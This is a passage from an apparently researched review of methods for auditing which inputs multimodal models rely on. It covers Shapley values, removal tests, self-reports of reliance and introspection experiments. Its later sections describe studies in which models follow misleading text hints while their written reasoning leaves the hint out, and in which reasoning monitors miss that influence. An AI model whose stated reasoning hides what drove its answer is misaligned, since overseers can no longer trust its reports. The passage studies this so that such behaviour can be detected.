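*v*(A and B) − *v*(A) − *v*(B) + *v*(neither)

| What the model needs | Accuracy with neither | With A only | With B only | With both | Loss from removing either | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either input | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
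| Both inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 |
| A for half the questions, B for the rest | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The Shapley value is the same in all three rows, so it cannot show whether the model could manage without an input. The loss from removing the input does show this, but it doesn't count evidence that another input duplicates. If an auditor reports the accuracy for every combination of inputs, readers can calculate both measures and the interaction.

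Even that table can mislead if it contains only averages. Suppose either input alone is enough for half of the questions and the model needs both for the other half. The average accuracies then match the third row, with an interaction of zero, although no individual question fits that pattern. Results for individual questions would reveal the mixture. *Lluna* (2026) reports the mean and median Shapley values of each modality and the share of test examples in which the value is positive.

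Zhao and colleagues removed only one input at a time, but their grid results indicate that some answers probably depended jointly on the map and the measurements. The average losses from removing each of these inputs add up to 1.01, while the average score with all inputs present was only about 0.85. If both averages cover the same cases and the two inputs contributed separately, the losses could not add up to more than the full score.

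### Running every combination

Testing every combination of *K* modalities takes 2^*K* runs, compared with *K* + 1 for single removals. That is 8 runs instead of 4 for three modalities, and 64 instead of 7 for six. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) computes exact Shapley values for six modalities. With twenty inputs, an exact calculation would take more than a million runs per question, so auditors usually average over a random sample of orders instead.

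In *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three models on questions about music videos, including a set designed to require both picture and sound. If the models needed both to answer these, removing the sound should have reduced them to guessing.

| Model | Correct with picture and sound (%) | Correct with picture only (%) |
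|---|---|---|
| VITA-1.5 7B | 57.8 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 52.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 62.0 | 58.0 |

The losses are small, and without sound-only accuracy they do not show whether the picture duplicated the sound or the models made little use of the sound. Fang and colleagues estimated the missing part from the models' predicted probabilities and found little redundancy. In all three models, information unique to the picture was the largest component, and synergy was much smaller. The models therefore appear to have answered these questions mainly from the picture.

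Removing one input is more informative when the model combines its inputs and they share little information. Xiu and colleagues found low redundancy between image and question in all 26 vision-language models they studied. On two of their benchmarks, models with more synergy lost more accuracy when the image was missing, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.74. The correlations were 0.46 and 0.40 on the two benchmarks that depended more on prior knowledge.

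Even when all the combinations are run, the results can depend on how "absent" is defined. *SHAPE* (2022), which used accuracy to compute Shapley values for modalities, identifies a problem with the case where every input is missing. If zeros replace all the inputs, the model always returns the same answer, which can depend on accidents of training. The accuracy of that answer then enters every Shapley value. The dementia study computed its values against two reference points, the prediction for an average patient and the average prediction over a sample of patients. For a model that filled gaps with average values, the two gave different attributions.

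### Corrupting video, audio and text

The *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, or OMD-Bench, tests models on all eight combinations of three inputs. It uses 27 objects and events, such as a barking dog or a ringing bell, each presented in a video, an audio clip and a written description. People could identify them about equally well from any one input, with success rates of 93% to 95%. To answer a question, a model must recognise the object and then recall a fact about it, such as the number of strings on a guitar.

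The researchers wrote 255 questions and, for each one, replaced every possible subset of the three inputs with material about other objects. Doing this for both real and synthetic recordings produced 4,080 test cases. Each question has four factual options and an option to abstain. Human annotators decided which response the evidence supported. They almost always chose the factual answer if at least one input was intact, and abstention if all three had been replaced.

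The table gives the average accuracy of ten models on the synthetic recordings. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

| Inputs left intact | Correct responses (%) |
|---|---|
| Video, audio and text | 90.0 |
| Video and text | 89.3 |
| Audio and text | 83.9 |
| Video and audio | 70.5 |
| Text only | 79.6 |
| Video only | 68.7 |
| Audio only | 36.4 |
| None | 52.6 |

OMD-Bench, unlike the grid audit, defines normalised reliance as the drop in accuracy from corrupting one input, divided by the accuracy with all inputs intact. Average reliance is 22% for text, 7% for video and 1% for audio. These scores need not sum to 100%, so a model that loses little accuracy under any corruption scores low on every input.

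The 6.1-point drop from corrupting the video understates the video's importance. Corrupting the text lowers the score by 19.5 points, so the two separate drops total 25.6, but corrupting both inputs together lowers it by 53.6. Text and video can therefore partly stand in for each other, as in the case where either input is enough. Some of the extra loss may instead come from the wrong evidence in the corrupted inputs.

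Audio has a negative Shapley value in seven of the ten models, and the study concludes that it is "actively detrimental in most models". The averages in the table give audio a value of −4.2 points, compared with +14.7 for video and +26.9 for text. The negative value comes entirely from the comparison in which video and text are both corrupted, where restoring the audio lowers the score from 52.6% to 36.4%. In the other three comparisons, intact audio raises the score by 0.7, 1.8 and 4.3 points.

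That comparison also changes what counts as correct. A model should abstain when every input is corrupted, but it should usually give the factual answer when only the audio is intact. A model that always abstained would score about 98% in the first condition and almost nothing in the second, so audio would appear harmful even though the model never used it.

The results for individual models fit this explanation. The three models with positive audio values (VideoLLaMA2, Phi-4 and Uni-MoE-2) scored lowest when everything was corrupted. Gemini 2.0 scored highest in that condition, at 81.8%, and has the most negative audio value.

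Counting only factual answers would probably make audio's average Shapley value positive. If the models spread their non-abstaining answers evenly over the four factual options, they would give the original answer in about 12% of the fully corrupted cases. Replacing 52.6% with 12% raises audio's average value to about +9 points. The low score with only audio intact is still a weakness, but the negative Shapley values are not good evidence that audio misleads the models.

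Abstention rates are also informative. With all three inputs corrupted, human annotators judged abstention correct in 97.6% of the synthetic cases, while VideoLLaMA2 abstained in 14.9% and Phi-4 in 18.4%. Gemini 2.0 abstained in 81.4%, but it also abstained in 43.8% of the cases with one intact input, where the annotators judged abstention correct in 1.2%. Part of its success therefore reflects a general readiness to abstain. Gemini 2.5 gave its chosen option an average probability of 96.9% even when every input was corrupted.

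The answer format also affects the measured reliance. When only the text was intact, the two Qwen3-Omni models answered about 80% of the questions correctly with answer options. Without options, their accuracy was between 0.8% and 4.3% across two versions of the prompt, the lowest of any condition with two corrupted inputs. The options may have helped by ruling out the wrong objects. For example, if a corrupted video shows a train but no option fits a train, the model may rely on the text instead. An auditor should therefore measure reliance in the format the model will use in practice.

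### Checking a measure against known reliance

A measure of reliance needs to be tested on models whose reliance is already known. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such models in *Which Modality Decides?* to test their method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution. The method searches for small edits to the image and text that change the audited model's prediction, rather than blanking an input. Two generative models propose plausible edits, and the search keeps those that make the original prediction less likely. The method requires the audited model's answer probabilities but not access to its internal workings.

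The method then scores four pairs: the original image and text, the two edited versions, and the two mixtures of original and edited. The score is the log-odds of the original prediction, log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], where *p* is its probability. Suppose the scores are 3 for the original pair, 2.5 for the original image with edited text, −1.5 for the edited image with original text, and −2 when both are edited. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

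- The image effect is 2.5 − (−2) = 4.5.
- The text effect is −1.5 − (−2) = 0.5.
- The interaction is 3 − 2.5 − (−1.5) + (−2) = 0.

The three terms sum to 5, the full difference between the original pair and the edited pair. Dividing each term's absolute value by the sum of the absolute values gives shares of 90%, 10% and 0%. The three-term decomposition, called Shapley–Taylor, reports the interaction separately, whereas ordinary Shapley values split it equally between the two inputs. In the two hard cases, the effects are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 when either input is enough, and 0, 0 and 0.5 when the model needs both.

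For the test, Hasić and colleagues paired pictures of coloured digits with text records containing a number chosen independently of the picture. They trained one Gemma-3-4B classifier to report the value in the picture (95.4% accuracy) and another to report the number in the text (100%). Because neither input gave any clue to the other, the first classifier had to be relying on the picture and the second on the text. They then checked how often several methods ranked the right input first, using 100 examples for each classifier.

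| Method | What it uses | Right for the picture classifier (%) | Right for the text classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Modality Attribution | Edits that change the prediction | 100 | 100 |
| InterSHAP | Modality contributions and interactions | 100 | 100 |
| KernelSHAP | Shapley values estimated from perturbations | 99.7 | 40.0 |
| MM-SHAP | Combined Shapley values of words and image regions | 28.0 | 97.0 |
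| Input×Gradient | Input values multiplied by the output's sensitivity to them | 94.3 | 12.0 |

Both classifiers need testing because a method that always named the text would score 100% on the text classifier. MM-SHAP leaned towards text, while Input×Gradient leaned towards the image. The new method gave the right input an average share of 87.7% for the picture classifier and 88.5% for the text classifier. InterSHAP gave slightly larger shares, so the new method's advantage is that its edits show what would change the prediction.

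Ranking the right input first is fairly easy when that input contains the whole answer. These scores do not show whether the interaction term correctly identifies duplicated evidence or joint dependence, the cases where single removals and Shapley values fail. Classifiers trained on duplicated digits, or on the sum of two digits, would test this.

Hasić and colleagues also planted shortcuts, such as a small corner marker that indicated the digit 0. On examples where the classifier followed the marker against the other evidence, the image's average share rose from 39.6% to 74.9%. The method flagged every such case as unusual and no normal ones, but each group had at most 15 examples. The method detects departures from the model's usual pattern, so it may miss a shortcut that the model uses all the time.

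Its percentages, like *b*, hide the size of the response. When the researchers erased one input completely, the other received 100% of the attribution by construction, however little it affected the prediction. Hasić and colleagues keep the signed, unnormalised terms for detecting unusual cases, and an auditor should report those terms along with the percentages.

The method also works on a commercial model if the developer's interface returns answer probabilities. On 47 dermatology cases given to Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, the average share for text rose from 29.8% for the shortest case descriptions to 52.7% for the longest, while the share for the image fell from 41.8% to 16.1%. One would expect this if longer descriptions contain more evidence, but these cases cannot confirm that the shares were right because nobody knew the model's true reliance.

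## What models say about their own reliance

An auditor can also ask a model what its answer depends on. The form of the reply determines how the auditor can check it. Suppose a model receives a film's plot summary, its poster, or both, and must list the film's genres.

| What the model states | Example | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Weights over the inputs | Plot 0.7, poster 0.3 | Its behaviour gives different weights |
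| The answer each input alone would support | The poster alone suggests "comedy" | It gives another answer when it sees only the poster |
| The answer it would give with a missing input restored | With the poster too, still "drama, crime" | It gives another list once it has the poster |
| That the evidence suffices | The plot settles the genres | Its list changes when it gets the poster |

The weights a model says it gave its inputs are the hardest claims to check. Zhao and colleagues ask for these weights in the grid audit but do not treat them as causal explanations. Whether a claim of 0.5 and 0.5 is true can depend on how behaviour is measured. When either input is enough by itself, Shapley values confirm the claim, but removing one input at a time leaves the answer unchanged and so gives no weights to compare with it.

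Weights that sum to one across the inputs also leave no share for what the model learned in training, which can contribute considerably to its answers. When Javadov and colleagues gave models only a film's title, Gemma 4 E2B kept 60% of the score it achieved with the plot and poster, and Qwen3.5 35B-A3B kept 93%.

The other three forms predict an answer, or whether it will change, so the auditor can check them by running the model. A claim of sufficiency, however, means both that the evidence settles the question and that more evidence would not change the model's answer. A plot summary may leave no doubt that a film is a comedy, while a gloomy poster would still lead the model to add "horror". The model is then right that the plot summary settles the genre, but wrong that the poster would not change its answer.

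### Asking ten models which inputs they needed

Javadov and colleagues tested these three forms on GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and eight open-weight models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. The main runs had extended reasoning switched off. There were four tasks:

- **mm-IMDb** asks for the genres of 300 films, given a plot summary and a poster. The input that settles the genres varies from film to film.
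- **IsoBench parity** asks whether a mathematical function is even, odd or neither, given its formula and its graph (384 problems).
- **IsoBench max-flow** asks for the largest possible flow between two points in a network, given a table of capacities and a drawing (128 problems). In both IsoBench tasks, the two inputs carry the same information.
- **GoldenView** asks 55 multiple-choice questions about driving scenes. The researchers split the six camera images into two sets of three, so the camera that annotators marked as decisive falls in only one set.

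In the retrospective test, a model receives both inputs, answers, and states what it would have answered from each input alone. An input counts as enough if the answer the model states for it matches the answer it gave from both. The researchers then run the model on each input alone and apply the same rule to its actual answers.

Suppose a model is given a film's plot and poster and answers "drama, crime". If it says it would have given the same list from the plot alone but only "drama" from the poster alone, it is claiming that the plot was enough. If it actually answers only "drama" from each one alone, neither was enough to produce the full list.

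The table gives the percentage of cases pooled across all ten models, first by the models' stated reliance and then by their behavior. The first input is the plot, the formula, the table of capacities or camera set A.

| Which input was enough? | mm-IMDb | Parity | Max-flow | GoldenView |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input only | 48.8 → 25.5 | 5.5 → 17.9 | 6.5 → 28.7 | 30.4 → 21.6 |
| Second input only | 8.3 → 16.9 | 1.8 → 0.9 | 3.1 → 5.8 | 27.2 → 14.3 |
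| Either one | 28.6 → 19.6 | 92.6 → 80.9 | 88.3 → 54.6 | 41.3 → 59.3 |
| Neither alone | 14.3 → 38.0 | 0.1 → 0.2 | 2.1 → 10.9 | 1.1 → 4.9 |

Adding the "either one" cases to the single-input cases shows which inputs the models overrated. On mm-IMDb, the models labeled the plot as enough in 77.4% of cases, but it was enough in 45.1%. For the poster, the two figures were almost equal, at 36.9% and 36.5%. On max-flow, the models labeled the drawing as enough in 91.4% of cases, but it was enough in 60.4%.

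Javadov and colleagues conclude that models overstate how often a single input is enough. On GoldenView, this holds only if one excludes the cases where either set alone was enough. With those cases included, the models reported that set A was enough in 71.7% of cases and set B in 68.5%, below the actual 80.9% and 73.6%.

Totals can also agree even when individual claims are wrong. For two small Gemma models, the stated and actual results matched in only about 42% of mm-IMDb cases.

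### Predicting the effect of a missing input

In the prospective test, the model receives one input and answers. It then predicts the answer it would give if it also had the missing input, and labels its evidence sufficient or insufficient. The researchers supply the missing input and check whether the answer changes. Ten models, four tasks and two possible missing inputs make 80 settings, and the table gives the median of the 20 settings for each task.

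| Task | Predicted change (%) | Actual change (%) | Called insufficient (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mm-IMDb | 9.6 | 70.1 | 11.6 | 77.6 | 13.9 |
| Parity | 0.0 | 7.4 | 0.1 | 29.4 | 0.0 |
| Max-flow | 0.0 | 34.4 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| GoldenView | 1.8 | 28.7 | 16.5 | 100.0 | 58.6 |

Precision is the share of "insufficient" claims that were followed by a changed answer. Recall is the share of changed answers for which the model had called its evidence insufficient.

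Actual change exceeded predicted change in 78 of the 80 settings. In the other two, restoring the input changed no answers, and predicted change did not exceed actual change in any setting.

A low predicted rate of change is not enough to show that a model lacks self-knowledge, because the model has to predict one specific answer. Suppose that seeing the poster would leave a model's genre list unchanged with probability 0.3, and would otherwise lead to one of seven other lists, each with probability 0.1. The current list is the best single guess, even though the answer will change 70% of the time. If every film were like this, a model with accurate estimates of these probabilities would predict no changes.

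The sufficiency question avoids this problem because the model does not have to name the new answer. When an answer has a 70% chance of changing, "insufficient" is the better choice. On mm-IMDb, the models chose it for a median of 11.6% of inputs and missed 86.1% of the changed answers. This is stronger evidence of overconfidence than the gap in predicted answers. The result does not carry over to every task, because "sufficient" is the better default when most answers stay the same.

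Javadov and colleagues describe the insufficiency claims as precise, but that precision has to be compared with how often answers change anyway. On mm-IMDb, a model that made these claims at random would be right about 70% of the time, so a precision of 77.6% is only slightly better. Among the eight open-weight models, the median advantage over random claims was 6.4 percentage points. The GoldenView result is clearer, because median precision is 100% even though fewer than a third of answers change. However, models made the claim on only 16.5% of the 55 questions, or about nine claims per setting.

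### How the prompt affects the result

The self-report prompt told the models to repeat their answer if the missing input would add nothing, and said that this was the expected response. The researchers tried four other wordings on Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B to see whether this hint kept predictions low. On mm-IMDb, deleting the hint raised the median predicted change from 10.3% to 32.0%. The actual rate for these two models was 68.8%, so the hint accounted for more than a third of the gap between predicted and actual change. Telling the models that a changed answer and an unchanged one were equally expected produced a median prediction of 17.6%. Listing "insufficient" before "sufficient" made little difference.

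Across all tasks, actual change still exceeded predicted change in 52 of the 64 settings with alternative wordings. The two were equal in eight settings, and actual change was smaller in four, by at most 6.9 points. So the direction of the result is fairly robust, but its size depends on the prompt.

Asking for a report also changes the answer the report is supposed to explain. On mm-IMDb, the open-weight models changed a median of 59.8% of their single-input answers when the prompt also asked for a report. Chance variation was much smaller, as repeating one fixed prompt on Gemma 4 E2B changed only one or two of 41 answers. Asking for a report lowered task scores by a median of 3.6 points across all settings, and by 18.4 points on max-flow when the models had both inputs.

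New instructions alone can change 59.8% of answers, which complicates the main comparison because its first answer comes from the self-report prompt and its second from a plain prompt. When both answers came from the plain prompt, the median actual change for the open-weight models on mm-IMDb fell from 72.2% to 60.6%, still far above the predicted 8.8%. Some of the remaining change may reflect sensitivity to any difference in the prompt, which Javadov and colleagues acknowledge they cannot separate from the effect of the restored evidence. A sham edit, such as rewording the plain prompt without adding an input, would provide a baseline.

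Part of the instability comes from the scoring rule, which counts a list with one added genre as a new answer. The researchers also tried a looser rule based on overlap, the number of genres in both lists divided by the number in either. When an overlap of at least 75% counted as the same answer, the open-weight models' actual rate of change was 62.9% and their predicted rate was 6.5%. At 50%, the rates were 22.1% and 0.4%. Large changes to the list were therefore much rarer than the changes counted in the headline figure, but the models hardly ever predicted them.

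Extended reasoning helped two small Gemma models judge whether their inputs were sufficient. On mm-IMDb, turning reasoning on increased the share of inputs they labeled insufficient from 4.1% to 24.1%, and recall rose from 4.5% to 24.9%. The gap between predicted and actual change stayed almost the same. The researchers did not test the two commercial models with reasoning on, so the results may not show those models at their best.

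### What a model used and what it ought to use

Every model was more accurate with the set of images that included the camera marked in GoldenView's annotations than with the other set, by a median of 27.9 points.

The models' own reports matched these annotations better than their behaviour did. When a model reported that a single set was enough, it named the marked set in 283 of 291 cases (97.3%). When only one set reproduced the model's answer, it was the marked set in 152 of 175 cases (86.9%). Behaviour also distinguished between the sets less often, because the model gave the same answer from either set in 60.5% of cases.

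Because the annotations are a form of required evidence, a model could match them by working out which camera *ought* to matter for the question. It could match them equally well by knowing which images it used, and its reports may reveal this better than removing inputs does.

The counts favour this second reading. In 23 cases, the unmarked set was the only one that reproduced the answer, but the reports named the unmarked set in only eight cases, so at least 15 of those 23 reports did not name it. The evidence is modest because, with only four options, some of the 23 matches may have been luck.

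In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a self-report is evidence of introspection only if the model could not have produced it from the input alone. They call this condition privileged access. Earlier experiments had asked models to predict labels that researchers derived from the models' own internal states. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers given only the input predicted these labels as well as the models did.

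The GoldenView reports do not meet this condition, because a model can choose a camera from the question and the pictures alone. *Where Does the Answer Come From?*, which introduced the annotations, includes a test in which models name the supporting camera without answering the question. GPT-5.4 chose correctly in 77.5% of cases and a Claude model in 82.6%, although neither had given an answer whose origin it could report.

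A model could often name the correct set without using the pictures. The front camera is the marked one in 38 of the 52 annotated questions, so a model that always named the set containing the front camera would be right on all 38. In a random split, each other camera has a 40% chance of landing in the same set as the front camera, so the model would also be right on about 5.6 of the remaining 14 questions, for an expected match of about 84%. Claude Sonnet 5's reports named the set containing the marked camera on 82.7% of the questions.

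IsoBench separates the two readings more clearly because the models' behaviour departs from what the task requires. Either the text or the picture is enough to solve each problem, and the models usually reported this, but they performed better with text than with pictures in 19 of 20 comparisons, by a median of 31.6 points on max-flow. In one setting, restoring the text changed about 82% of a model's answers, yet no model predicted a change in more than 2.3% of cases in any setting of either IsoBench task. The reports correctly described the problems but did not reflect the models' own difficulty with the pictures.

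These results suggest that the models were mostly judging the task. Their insufficiency claims on mm-IMDb were slightly better than random, which could reflect some self-knowledge, but a model could also make such claims by noticing that a plot summary is vague.

### Models trained on known weights

A stronger test needs a model whose reliance nobody could guess from the task. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, created such models by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 imaginary customers, including Macbeth, who was shopping for a flat. Each choice was between two options that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for a flat.

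The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. They multiplied each option's scaled attribute values by the weights and added the results. The option with the higher total was the correct choice. They trained the models on 50 choices per customer without giving them the weights. A customer such as Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, so the models could not infer his preferences from common sense.

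Plunkett and colleagues then gave the models new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights that best explained their decisions. The estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers used separate conversations to ask the models how heavily they weighed each attribute, so the models could not infer the weights from their choices.

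The fine-tuned models' reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before fine-tuning, the models' reports correlated with the same learned weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. The fine-tuned models had therefore acquired information about their new preferences. Their reports were still rough, since a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the weights.

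Further training on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for customers not in those examples. It also improved reports about preferences the researchers had not trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

This design removes the main ambiguity of the GoldenView result, because a model that reported what ought to matter would fail. Success still does not show that the models examined their decision process. Plunkett and colleagues note that learning the preferences may also have taught the models to describe them, without inspecting their choices as they make them. Singh and colleagues likewise distinguish stored knowledge about oneself from monitoring a decision as it happens.

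A model can also learn to choose well without learning to report accurately on its choices. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models and followed a 32-billion-parameter version during training. At an early checkpoint, the weights behind its choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to choose well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a model that performs a task well also describes it accurately.

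Another text-only experiment is closer to an audit by removal. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and asked the model whether removing the hint would change its answer. They chose the cases so that the answer changed about half the time. Without special training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, an underestimate much like the one in the missing-modality study.

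Li and colleagues then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B and a copy of Llama-3.1-8B to predict what the original Qwen3-8B would do. The Qwen copy was completely right in 83.4% of cases and the Llama copy in 58.1%. If self-reports were only sensible inferences from the question, the two should have done about equally well, unless Qwen was the better learner. The same comparison would be useful on GoldenView. If another model described a model's reliance as accurately as the model itself did, the self-reports would contain no special self-knowledge.

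None of these experiments shows that a multimodal model can report how much it used an image. Plunkett and colleagues tested lasting preferences about attributes listed in text, and a model can store such preferences during training. But reliance on an image can change with every question, depending on what the picture shows and how well the model reads it. A multimodal version of their experiment could train a model to follow the picture for some randomly chosen customers and the text for the others, then ask which source it follows for each customer. Hasić and colleagues knew what their digit classifiers relied on but did not ask them for self-reports.

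### Stated rules that models break

A self-report can also be a general rule, which an auditor can test on many cases. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) asked models what share of an object's pixels must have a colour before the object counts as that colour. They also partly coloured in black-and-white line drawings of objects and asked the models what colour each object was. A model that sets the threshold at 50% should call an apple red when 60% of it is red, and white when only 40% is.

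The drawings showed plain shapes and the same kinds of objects in both usual and unusual colours. GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases where the object is strongly associated with a colour. In one example, it set a threshold of 50%, described an apple as predominantly white, and still answered "red". Four of the five models named a colour for 15% to 25% of the objects that had no colour. They did not do this for shapes, which suggests that the answers came from knowledge about the objects.

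Differences in the drawings do not explain the effect. When Nemitz and colleagues compared objects and shapes with similar amounts of colour, the models still followed their rules less often for objects in their usual colours, by between 5 points (Claude Opus 4.6) and 32 points (Qwen3.5-9B). Misjudging the amount of colour cannot fully explain the effect either, because GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 estimated it accurately when asked. The other three models tended to overestimate it, which may account for some of their violations.

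The study also tested 173 people and concluded that they were faithful to their rules, though by the standard applied to the models they often were not. People who stated a threshold before seeing the drawings put it at about 60% on average, but began naming the colour at about 33%. Nemitz and colleagues attribute this to a known tendency to overestimate coloured areas, but the 10% to 20% overestimates they cite do not fully explain a gap of 27 points. The stronger contrast with the models is that people followed their rules about equally well for objects and shapes, within 2 points.

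The models' rules also shifted with the picture. Qwen3.5-9B gave an average threshold of about 30% for objects with no colour and more than 60% for fully coloured ones. The shift was much smaller for GPT-5. An auditor can prevent this shift by asking for the rule before showing the picture. But the models still followed their rules less well when they had prior knowledge of an object's colour, and this was true for every way of asking that the researchers tried.

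## Whether written reasoning shows which modality was used

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model generates one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it, so the chain of thought becomes part of the input that produces the answer, unlike a self-report that an auditor requests afterward.

A model's written reasoning may not accurately show which modality it used. In the grid example, a model could write two paragraphs about voltages and then give the event name it copied from the report. A fluent description of an image is weak evidence that the model used it, since models also describe images they never received. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) shows that correct answers can follow steps that don't match the image, and wrong answers can follow steps that do.

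*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) compared reasoning written before the answer with explanations written afterwards. The researchers used an image editor to remove one object, such as a backpack, from each photograph and gave eight open-weight models both versions. They correlated the shift in the answer probabilities with whether the model's text mentioned the object. The average correlations on two datasets were 0.200 and 0.129 for the reasoning, and 0.303 and 0.264 for the explanations.

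All four correlations are weak, and the difference may not mean that reasoning written before the answer is less faithful. In a sham edit, the editor re-rendered the photographs without removing anything. Only one model was tested this way. When it reasoned first, the sham edit shifted its answers 57% as much as removing the object did, compared with 36% when it answered first. Reasoning first seems to add variation unrelated to the object, which would lower the correlation even if the text were equally accurate.

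### Hints in text-only models

The usual test of written reasoning was developed on text-only models. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) traces it to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that biasing features in a prompt could influence a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues (2025) then tested models trained to reason at length, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. For some types of hint, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in as few as 25% of the cases where the hint had influenced the answer.

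Young's experiment covered 12 open-weight models and 10,506 answers that followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, keywords related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer shown to the user, and in another 11.8% they appeared in neither. An auditor therefore needs the full reasoning, which some commercial developers replace with a summary.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. When they sampled Gemma 3 4B's reasoning 16 times, it mentioned the hint, an answer suggested by a professor, at least once in close to 90% of cases. Sampling this many times can produce a high figure even if the model seldom mentions the hint, since a model that mentioned it in only 13% of its samples would do so at least once in 89% of cases.

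Their causal test is stronger. They gave models the original question without the hint, along with the reasoning the models had written when the hint was present. The hinted answer became more likely even though that reasoning never mentioned the hint. Reasoning can pass on a cue's influence without naming the cue, so an auditor who searches only for mentions of the cue will miss that influence.

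### When a model settles on its answer

Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, studied 18 models, 12 with ordinary instruction training and six with training in extended reasoning. They cut off each model's reasoning after every step and recorded the probability it gave to each answer option.

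The models often favoured their final answer before they wrote anything, or within the first few reasoning steps. Later steps usually made them more confident in it, whether it was right or wrong. If a model has already settled on an answer, the reasoning it then writes may justify that answer without having produced it.

Not every model committed to an answer early. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking attempted 436 geometry problems with and without reasoning, and the reasoning clearly contributed to many of its answers. On the version with the most text, reasoning corrected 185 wrong answers and made five right ones wrong. When the whole problem was in the image, reasoning corrected 162 and made 16 wrong. Without reasoning, the model got only 25% to 29% right, about what guessing would achieve, so it had little to commit to beforehand.

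### Misleading text next to a problem in an image

To test whether a model's reasoning reveals which modality decided its answer, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues needed cases where they already knew the modality. They used the version of the problems that puts the question, diagram and options all in the image, and added a misleading hint as text. One hint read "A professor at Stanford has indicated the answer is B." Others gave a user's opinion, an answer bought from an exam official, or a line of debugging output. The problem could be solved from the image alone, so a model that followed the hint was relying on text.

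This part of the study covered four models: two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, which has ordinary instruction training, and two of Qwen3-VL-Thinking. Each model answered every problem ten times with the hint and ten times without it. The researchers kept only problems that the model got right more than half the time without the hint. They measured the hint's influence as the total effect:

TE = Pr(*Y* = 1 | *X* = 1) − Pr(*Y* = 1 | *X* = 0)

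Here *X* is 1 when the hint is present, and *Y* is 1 when the model chooses the hinted answer. If a model chooses that answer in seven of ten attempts with the hint and one of ten without it, the total effect is 0.6. Every hint except the debugging output consistently shifted answers, and the professor's suggestion shifted them more than the user's.

A separate model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, then evaluated the reasoning in two tasks. In hint detection, it received the hint and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. In modality attribution, it judged whether the answer was based on the image, without being told of any hint.

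The score for both tasks is sensitivity (the share of influenced answers that the reader catches) multiplied by specificity (the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears). A perfect reader scores 1, one that guesses by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags every answer scores 1 × 0 = 0. The score also uses the total effect to account for hinted answers that the model would have chosen anyway, about one of the seven in the example above.

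### Why longer reasoning can mislead a reader

For the Qwen2.5-VL models, the reader did better at modality attribution, where it wasn't told the hint, but for the Qwen3-VL-Thinking models, it did better when it was told what to look for.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B received a hint that the answer was D, 90°. It calculated 55°, noted that this matched none of the options, and answered D without explanation. One reader, who was looking for mentions of the hint, found none and concluded that the model had ignored it. Another, who was judging which modality the model had used, noticed that the calculation did not support the answer.

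Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking correctly calculated a length of 2√3 from the diagram, which was option D. It then noted that the professor had said C, checked its calculation again, and answered C. The reader that knew about the hint detected its influence on the answer. The other reader judged the answer visually grounded because nearly all of the long reasoning referred to the diagram.

Longer reasoning leaves more room to mention a cue, but it also contains more genuine observations about the image. A reader who judges the text as a whole can overlook the one line where the decision changes. In the second example, the model's answer visibly contradicted its written observations. The reader's instructions said that such an answer did not count as grounded, so the reader made a mistake. Asking the reader separately whether the final answer follows from the last calculation might prevent such mistakes.

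Changing the reader model did not improve modality attribution. GPT-5.4-mini scored about the same in a limited check, and InternVL3-38B scored lower. It is also unclear how much of the difference between the two groups of models comes from length, because they also differ in generation and training.

Drawing the hint into the image gave broadly similar results for most hints. When the hint is in the image, a reader could correctly say that the model relied on the image but miss that it used a forbidden cue.

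### Cues that the reasoning leaves out

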